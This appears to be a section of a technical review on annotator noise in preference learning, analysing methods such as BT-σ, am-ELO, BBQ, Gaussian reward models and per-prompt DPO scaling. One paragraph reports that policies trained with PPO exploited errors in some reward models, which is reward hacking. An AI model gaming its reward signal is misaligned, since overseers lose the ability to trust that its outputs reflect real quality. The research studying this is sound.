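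Wu's annotators relabeled pairs from HH-RLHF, an older public dataset, and agreed with the existing labels only 56% of the time. The dataset's creators had agreed with its annotators 63% of the time. If noise were the only cause of disagreement and equally large for Wu's annotators and the original ones, 56% agreement would mean that people picked the better response about 67% of the time. But the two groups of annotators may also have had different standards, which comparing their labels cannot distinguish from noise.

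Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched for repeated judgments in two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts are. Both datasets contain scores on a 100-point scale instead of choices between two responses. They counted two scores from the same person for very similar items as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. By that standard, 20% of such pairs were inconsistent in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. The median PRISM annotator was inconsistent 56% of the time, so a few consistent people probably contributed a large share of the pairs.

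In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt and response were identical each time. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, meaning ratings from people with no real preference, and 14 as constructed preferences, meaning views formed on the spot. For example, one annotator scored a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

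All the inconsistencies about generic content fell into the first class, and those about contested values mostly fell into the second. This pattern arises partly because the researchers used the content to decide the class, so it does not by itself show that noise depends on the prompt. The 44 cases also exclude everyone who gave similar scores twice, so they do not show which kind of content people judge most consistently. A person may also use the scale differently on different days, which would change the scores of both responses in a pair but not necessarily the choice between them.

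In PluriHarms, 17% of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points on three pairs of prompts with nearly the same meaning. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and a rephrased version 0. These differences combine noise with real reactions to the change in wording. In four other pairs, one prompt was clearly more harmful than the other, and annotators put them in the wrong order by more than 15 points in 8% of the paired ratings.

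Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a richer noise model would not be enough, because less consistent annotators also tend to give lower harm ratings. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Excluding highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. However, ordinary noise could produce some of this pattern, because the scale stops at 100. An error about a clearly harmful prompt can only lower its score, and someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing annotators at random would also reverse some close verdicts.

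They found that demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioral variables explained little or none of the variation in how inconsistent people were. The datasets and measures differ, but this result is a further reason to doubt that the higher β Liu and colleagues estimated for older PRISM participants reflects greater care.

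## Experiments with language-model judges and reward models

Developers now also use language models as judges, to rank responses and label training data. A language model can compare every pair in a set, in both orders, and give a probability for each choice instead of a single pick. Its noise level is therefore much easier to estimate than that of a person who labels a few dozen pairs.

### A noise scale for each AI judge

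Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, ranked texts with a panel of eight language models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. Their method, BT-σ, assumes that judge k prefers text i to text j with probability

P(i over j) = σ((r_i − r_j)/s_k),

where s_k is the judge's noise scale, so the judge's β is 1/s_k. (The paper writes the scale as σ_k, which gives the method its name.) Each probability counts as a fractional vote, so a judge that gives i a 70% chance adds 0.7 of a win to i and 0.3 to j. The fit adjusts the rewards and the eight scales together, without any human labels.

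Judges often favor whichever text comes first, so Qian and colleagues average the probabilities from the two orders before fitting. For example, if a judge gives the first text an 80% chance of being better in either order, the corrected probability is 50% for each text.

They tested the method on three public datasets. SummEval has 100 news articles with 16 summaries each, and people scored the summaries for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. Topical-Chat has 60 dialogues with six candidate replies each, and NovelEval has 21 questions with passages to rank by relevance. The table shows the rank correlation with the human scores, multiplied by 100 and averaged over the four qualities scored in each dataset.

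| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the judges' probabilities | 45.2 | 54.6 |
| Single-scale fit to probabilities | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| BT-σ | 50.5 | 59.8 |
| Single-scale fit to picks only | 47.3 | 57.3 |
| BT-σ with picks only | 48.3 | 60.2 |

BT-σ beats averaging by more than five points on both datasets, but most of this gain does not come from the noise scales. Because every judge compared every pair, a single-scale fit ranks texts by their average win rate, so averaging the order-corrected probabilities would have produced the same ranking. The first two rows probably differ because the researchers corrected for order before the Bradley–Terry fits but not before averaging.

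The scales themselves add 1.1 points on SummEval and 1.3 on Topical-Chat. On SummEval, the gain is mostly in coherence, which rises by 3.4 points, while factual consistency falls slightly. The paper's significance tests compare the new methods with plain averaging, so they do not cover the smaller gain from the scales.

BT-σ probably helps because the judges make errors that the model does not describe, and it gives the most erratic judges less weight. This gain cannot come from correcting a reversal caused by the judges' different β's, because the balanced schedule would already have kept the true order if the judges differed only in β.

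The best single judge, Gemma-2-9B, scored 50.4 on SummEval, almost as high as the whole panel with BT-σ. But without human scores, a developer would not know which judge to pick. On SummEval, the correlation between fitted sharpness, 1/s_k, and a judge's agreement with the human scores was 72%, and the rank correlation was 86%. With eight judges, a 95% interval for the 72% figure runs from about 4% to 95%, and one very weak judge, Llama-3.2-3B, may account for much of the correlation.

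Sharpness also mixes a judge's confidence with its accuracy. Suppose one judge always gives the better text a 90% chance and another always gives it 60%. Their log odds are 2.2 and 0.4, so the first judge's fitted β is more than five times the second's, although both always favor the better text and differ only in confidence. A human annotator who gives one pick at a time and chooses the better text 60% of the time, by contrast, is wrong 40% of the time.

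Sharpness was more closely related to internal consistency. Its correlation with the absence of cycles in a judge's preferences was 90% on SummEval. Qian and colleagues suggest that BT-σ can therefore give more weight to a consistent minority of judges even when they disagree with the rest. That may happen if the other judges are nearly random. But once the shared rewards follow the majority, a judge with a perfectly consistent but unrelated ranking gets a β near zero. If most judges consistently favor long texts, the final ranking will also favor them.

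Qian and colleagues also tried adjusting each judge's confidence to match human scores before fitting a single-scale model. This reached 50.2 on SummEval and 58.4 on Topical-Chat, slightly below BT-σ, even though the adjustment used human scores from the test data. They report further gains for BT-σ on NovelEval after excluding questions where the averaged ranking had almost no correlation with the human ranking, which a developer without human labels could not do.

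### Human voters who guess

Sites that rank language models by human votes often use Elo ratings, a system from chess that adjusts two competitors' scores after each contest. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, point out that each Elo update is one step in fitting a Bradley–Terry model to a single vote, so the final scores depend on the order of the votes. Their method fits all the votes at once and multiplies each score difference by the voter's ability, θ_k, which is the voter's β. The formula is therefore the same as in BT-σ.

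Unlike BT-σ, am-ELO can give negative abilities to voters who tend to pick the worse response. Like Jin and colleagues' method, it has to assume that most voters are honest, which it does by requiring the abilities to add up to 1. It sets aside voters with few votes until they have cast more, and warns or excludes those with low ability.

In simulations with disruptive voters, am-ELO reduced the inconsistency of the scores to 30% of its level under ordinary Elo. Some of that improvement presumably comes from fitting all the votes at once rather than from estimating each voter's ability. The paper also suggests paying voters in proportion to their ability. This might be unwise, because ability measures agreement with the fitted ranking, so a voter could earn more by guessing how others will vote.

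Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, model careless voters differently. In their method, BBQ, voter k makes an informed choice with probability q_k and otherwise flips a coin:

P(i over j) = q_k σ(r_i − r_j) + (1 − q_k)/2.

This is Christiano and colleagues' model, except that each voter has a separate rate of random answers instead of a fixed 10%. Random answers differ in effect from a low β mainly on easy pairs. The table compares an informed voter with two unreliable ones who are equally accurate when the gap is 1.

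| True gap | Informed voter | Lower scale (β = 0.5) | Random answers (q = 0.53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 62% | 62% |
| 3 | 95% | 82% | 74% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 95% | 76% |

A voter with a low β still recognizes a gibberish answer, but one who clicks at random on half the questions will sometimes choose it. A mixture that includes random clicks is therefore probably a better model of inattention, and a low β is probably a better model of limited discernment.

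The two models also treat surprising votes differently. With a separate scale, one mistaken vote by a voter with a high β can change the estimated rewards a lot. BBQ calculates the probability that each vote was informed. For a voter with q = 0.8, a vote with a 95% chance under the current rewards has an 88% probability of being informed, but a vote with a 5% chance has only a 29% probability. BBQ weights each vote by this probability, updates the rewards and the q's, and repeats. No round worsens the fit, but the procedure may stop at a local optimum.

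Aczel and colleagues compared BBQ with a Bayesian Bradley–Terry fit that treats all voters alike, and with CrowdBT, the older method that also estimates each voter's reliability. They repeatedly resampled the voters in each dataset and counted how often each method ranked the reference winner first. One dataset contains votes on 28 image-compression models.

| Voters in the image study | Bradley–Terry | CrowdBT | BBQ |
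|---|---|---|---|
| Passed a vision and display check | 98.9% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Unscreened | 23.6% | 32.4% | 61.4% |

The difference for the unscreened voters is large only for first place. Kendall's tau for the whole ranking was nearly the same, at 0.843 with BBQ and 0.837 with Bradley–Terry. For the screened voters, BBQ's tau was slightly lower than the other two. On HUMAINE, a set of more than 100,000 comparisons of language models, BBQ found the winner in 98.5% of samples and Bradley–Terry in 97.4%.

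Estimating reliability thus helps most when some voters are unreliable and the leaders are close. It also requires several votes from each person. The paper discloses that Aczel and Theis worked at Mabyduck, which sells this kind of evaluation and funded the image study.

Because q_k cannot be negative, BBQ can ignore a contrary voter but, unlike am-ELO, cannot reverse their votes. Ignoring the votes is safer when a voter has cast only a few, since someone who guesses will often fall below 50% agreement by chance.

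### Reward models that also predict a spread

A reward model must score responses that no annotator has seen, so estimating a separate noise level for each training item is not enough. The Gaussian reward model of Fang and colleagues predicts a mean r and a spread s from the text, as in Thurstone's Case III. It uses a Llama language model with two outputs instead of the usual one, and the second output passes through a function that keeps the variance positive.

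The training loss for a pair is

−[c log Φ(z) + (1 − c) log(1 − Φ(z))], where z = (r₁ − r₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²),

and c is the share of annotators who preferred the first response. If three of four preferred it, the loss is lowest at z = 0.67, which many combinations of gap and spreads can produce.

The anchored version adds a second loss, with a weight of 0.1, for predicting whether a response falls in the bottom quarter, middle half or top quarter of quality. These labels supply the two thresholds that, in theory, identify the mean and spread. Fang and colleagues took the labels from either the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 or one of two language models acting as judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

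They trained the models on four datasets that each have several judgments per pair, then tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The last column shows the range across the three label sources.

| Training data | Model size (parameters) | Bradley–Terry | Gaussian | Gaussian with anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 1 billion | 44.7% | 48.1% | 55.6–67.0% |
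| MultiPref | 3 billion | 71.7% | 73.2% | 78.4–82.1% |
| MultiPref | 8 billion | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.7–83.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | 1 billion | 72.2% | 68.7% | 72.7–74.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | 8 billion | 87.1% | 88.2% | 87.6–88.8% |
| HelpSteer3 | 1 billion | 69.1% | 65.7% | 70.0–71.6% |
| HelpSteer3 | 3 billion | 79.4% | 78.7% | 79.9–83.8% |
| PersonalLLM | 1 billion | 71.3% | 70.6% | 70.3–71.7% |

A spread output alone gives no consistent advantage. It helped on MultiPref but hurt the smallest model on the other three datasets. For the 3-billion-parameter model on MultiPref, training Bradley–Terry on majority verdicts instead of vote shares did better (75.9%) than adding the spread (73.2%).

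Anchors helped in nearly every case, but the results were less clear on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences. After training on MultiPref, the 3-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model scored 59.3%. The Gaussian model scored 57.7%, the version with DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors 58.2%, and one of the other two anchored versions only 56.3%. At 8 billion parameters the drop disappeared. Bradley–Terry scored 60.4%, and the anchored versions scored between 60.5% and 61.3%.

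The comparison is also uneven because the anchored models received outside information about quality, while the Bradley–Terry and Gaussian baselines learned from the preference data alone. Skywork-Reward-V2, which supplied the labels for the 82.1% result, itself scores 93.1% on RewardBench, so the anchored model may have improved largely by learning from a better reward model. In at least some cases, though, copying the labeler can't explain the whole result, since the model trained on HelpSteer3 with labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 83.8%, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash scores 81.7% by itself.

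A fairer baseline would give a Bradley–Terry or fixed-spread model the same quality labels. The anchor loss still works if every response has the same spread, so building this baseline would require little more than removing the second output. If it also reached 82%, the benefit would come from the labels rather than from modeling unequal noise.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) adds quality labels without changing the type of model. Its reward model assigns a probability to each of several ratings for a response. The predicted preference is the chance that a rating drawn for one response is higher than a rating drawn for the other. Unlike a single mean and spread, the rating probabilities can represent a response that some people would rate very high and others very low.

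Training this model with labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" raised its PPE-P accuracy by 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points at four model sizes, but lowered its RewardBench accuracy by 0.2 to 2.4 points. Quality labels therefore do not always produce gains like those in Fang and colleagues' experiments, and the source of the labels probably matters. One reason to give the PPE-P results more weight is that RewardBench has known contamination problems, meaning that some models may have trained on examples similar or identical to those in the benchmark. The paper leaves RewardBench out of one of its averages because of this.

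### Choosing responses and training with the fitted rewards

Fang and colleagues also used their reward models to improve a language model with 1 billion parameters, through both best-of-N selection and PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. In best-of-N selection, the language model generates N responses and the one with the highest reward is kept. The researchers scored the results on 500 new prompts with UltraRM-13b, a separate and larger reward model, as a stand-in for true quality.

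The anchored models did best in best-of-N selection, with N up to 64, and the version with Skywork labels came first. The other three models did about equally well. Differences were larger in PPO. When trained on rewards from the Gaussian model or the Bradley–Terry model fitted to majority verdicts, the language model soon produced worse responses because it learned to exploit errors in those rewards. Training with the anchored models remained stable. Outputting a spread alone therefore did not protect against this reward hacking, and the anchored models may again have benefited from their outside labels.

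Fang and colleagues then used the anchored model in best-of-N selection to choose the response with the highest r + Φ⁻¹(p)s, the p-th quantile of its predicted reward, instead of the one with the highest mean. At the 25th percentile, this subtracts about two thirds of the spread s from the mean r. Responses chosen using lower quantiles scored higher under UltraRM-13b.

Subtracting the spread from the predicted mean helps in practice, which suggests that the fitted spread measures more than annotator noise. If the predicted means were exactly right, choosing the highest mean would give the best average quality, and subtracting the spread could only make the result worse. The penalty probably helps because the model tends to overestimate the means of responses with a large predicted spread. These errors matter a great deal when a developer picks the top response out of 64.

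### A noise scale for each prompt

DPO has no separate reward model. It treats the change in a response's log probability during training, multiplied by a constant, as that response's reward. Khorasani and colleagues add a noise scale for each prompt and a margin that depends on how strongly annotators preferred the chosen response. They learn the scale in four steps:

1. Divide the training prompts into five groups, and train five pilot models, each on four of the groups.
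2. For each comparison, calculate the reward gap according to the pilot that did not train on that prompt.
3. Fit a small network that predicts the scale q from features of the prompt. Keep q between ½ and 2, with a geometric mean of 1 over the training prompts.
4. Freeze this network and train the final language model with the predicted scales.

The held-out pilots matter because a model can memorize its own training pairs, which would make its reward gaps misleadingly large.

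The scale can enter the loss in two ways. If g is the reward gap between the preferred and the rejected response, and m is the margin, the loss is −log σ(t), with either

t = (g − m)/q or t = g/q − m.

The margin m is 1, 2 or 3, depending on the strength of the preference. Suppose that m = 2 and q = 2. With the first formula, t is positive once the gap g exceeds 2, and this threshold is the same for any q. With the second, g must exceed 4. In the first formula, q changes only how strongly the loss responds near the margin. When g = m, the push to widen the gap is four times as strong at q = ½ as at q = 2.

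The best version uses the first formula and divides each response's log-probability change by the number of tokens in the response. Khorasani and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer3 and compared its responses with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO. They used a Skywork reward model as the judge and counted a tie as half a win.

| Strength margin | Length normalization | Learned scale | Wins over DPO, 400 prompts | Wins over DPO, 800 prompts |
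|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | 58.1% | 54.8% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 59.4% | 55.8% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 62.0% | 56.6% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 68.0% | 65.3% |

The 800-prompt results are the better test, because the researchers selected the final version on the 400-prompt set. The last two rows differ only in the scale, which is learned in one and fixed at q = 1 in the other. In a direct comparison on the 800 prompts, the model with the learned scale beat the one with q = 1 in 57.7% of cases, with a 95% interval from 54.3% to 61.0%. Its responses were slightly shorter, so a preference for longer answers cannot explain the result.

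A different judge, GPT-4.1, gave results in the same direction on another set of 805 prompts. The length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4-Turbo was 21.6% for the model with the learned scale, 17.8% with q = 1 and 16.4% for DPO.

In the first two rows, the learned scale added only about one point. That comparison is harder to interpret because the scale in the second row came from pilots with 1 billion parameters. When the final model also had 1 billion parameters, adding the scale without length normalization raised the win rate from 50.6% to 55.9% on the 800 prompts. These main results come from one training run per method, and the intervals do not include variation between runs. The learned scale also requires training five extra models.

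So the scale seems to improve training, but it need not reflect noise in the annotators' judgments. The network's q depends on whether the pilot's reward gap reaches the margin. If the gap is 1 and the margin is 3, raising q from 1 to 2 reduces the loss from 2.13 to 1.31. If the gap exceeds the margin, a smaller q reduces the loss. A prompt on which every annotator strongly prefers one response has the largest margin, so it may get a large q because the pilot has learned too small a gap. A true noise scale would usually be small for such a prompt.

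An earlier version learned the scale and the policy together. Most gaps fell short of their margins, and the scale averaged 1.99 out of a maximum of 2 and hardly differed between prompts. Fixing the scale's geometric mean at 1 prevents this, but it also forces the scale below 1 for some prompts whenever it rises above 1 for others.

Response length can also produce differences in scale. DPO's reward adds up changes over all tokens, so a longer response tends to have a larger reward, positive or negative. Khorasani and colleagues consider two prompts with the same average length and the same margin, where the pilot's gap per token is exactly right for a response of average length. If the margin is 2, and lengths are 50% above or below the average on the first prompt and 25% above or below it on the second, the gaps are 1 or 3 on the first prompt and 1.5 or 2.5 on the second.

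Without a penalty on unequal scales, the best fit gives the first prompt a scale of 1.41 and the second 0.71. The first scale is larger only because that prompt's gaps miss the margin by more, not because the annotators differ. Dividing by the number of tokens removes the difference, which is one reason the final method normalizes by length. The proof shows that scales can differ even when annotators don't, but not how much of the variation in the fitted scales this effect explains.

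### Adaptive preference scaling

An earlier method, *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Hong and colleagues, 2024), learns a scale for each comparison. As Khorasani and colleagues describe it, the DPO version divides the reward gap by the scale and then multiplies the whole loss by the same number:

loss = −q log σ(g/q).

In one dialogue experiment, this method won 56.0% of comparisons with the original model, against 53.4% for DPO.

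The extra multiplication changes the meaning of q. Reducing q always lowers this loss, most quickly when the predicted choice is close to an even split, so a penalty must keep q from shrinking too far. If the penalty is the same for all pairs, those with nearly equal rewards get the smallest scales and those with large gaps get the largest. A noise model would be more likely to assign large scales to pairs that look evenly matched. Although q divides the reward gap in both cases, Hong and colleagues' scale is better understood as a way to control training than as an estimate of noise.

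### Whether better scores mean that the noise was recovered

Another of Khorasani and colleagues' experiments gives the clearest evidence that a scale can be useful without measuring noise. They trained a network to predict how much annotators' ratings of a pair differed. On prompts outside its training data, its predictions correlated with the actual disagreement at only 0.015, or 0.027 when the network was also given the responses. Yet a model trained with the prompt-only network's scales beat DPO in 56.0% of comparisons on the 400 prompts and 54.4% on the 800. A second training run reached 55.1% on the 800 prompts.

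Those models also used strength margins, but margins alone gave win rates of only 50.5% and 50.6% in the first run. The scales may therefore have helped even though they were almost unrelated to disagreement, perhaps by changing how much each prompt contributed to training.

Fitted scales can differ even when the prompts are indistinguishable. Khorasani and colleagues give an example with two prompts whose gaps both exceed the margin by 0.55. The two scales must have a geometric mean of 1. Making one slightly larger than 1 and the other slightly smaller gives a lower total loss than setting both to 1, so the fitted scales differ.

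Fang and colleagues tested whether their model separated quality from uncertainty by measuring the correlation between its predicted mean and spread. Without anchors, the correlation was strong, which suggests that the model did not separate the two. Anchors weakened the correlation. This result is encouraging but inconclusive, because random spreads would also be uncorrelated with the mean.

Their simulations give stronger evidence, because the true spreads are known. The anchored model recovered both the means and the spreads. It did better than the model without anchors, even when up to 40% of the quality labels were wrong. However, the simulated labels came from the same fluctuating values as the comparisons, unlike the model-generated labels in the experiments with real data.

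None of these scores shows whether a method corrected a ranking reversal. Testing that would require finding pairs that a single-scale fit orders wrongly because of unequal noise, then checking whether the new method orders them correctly. A rise in average accuracy could instead come from better labels, less overfitting or a different weighting of the training data.

Such corrections may also do little to raise scores on benchmarks based on human votes. In the earlier pair with a large hidden difference, annotators choose the better response only 52.5% of the time, so a reward model agrees with 52.5% of the votes if it orders the pair correctly and 47.5% if it doesn't. If a tenth of a benchmark consisted of such pairs, correcting every one would raise the score by only half a percentage point.
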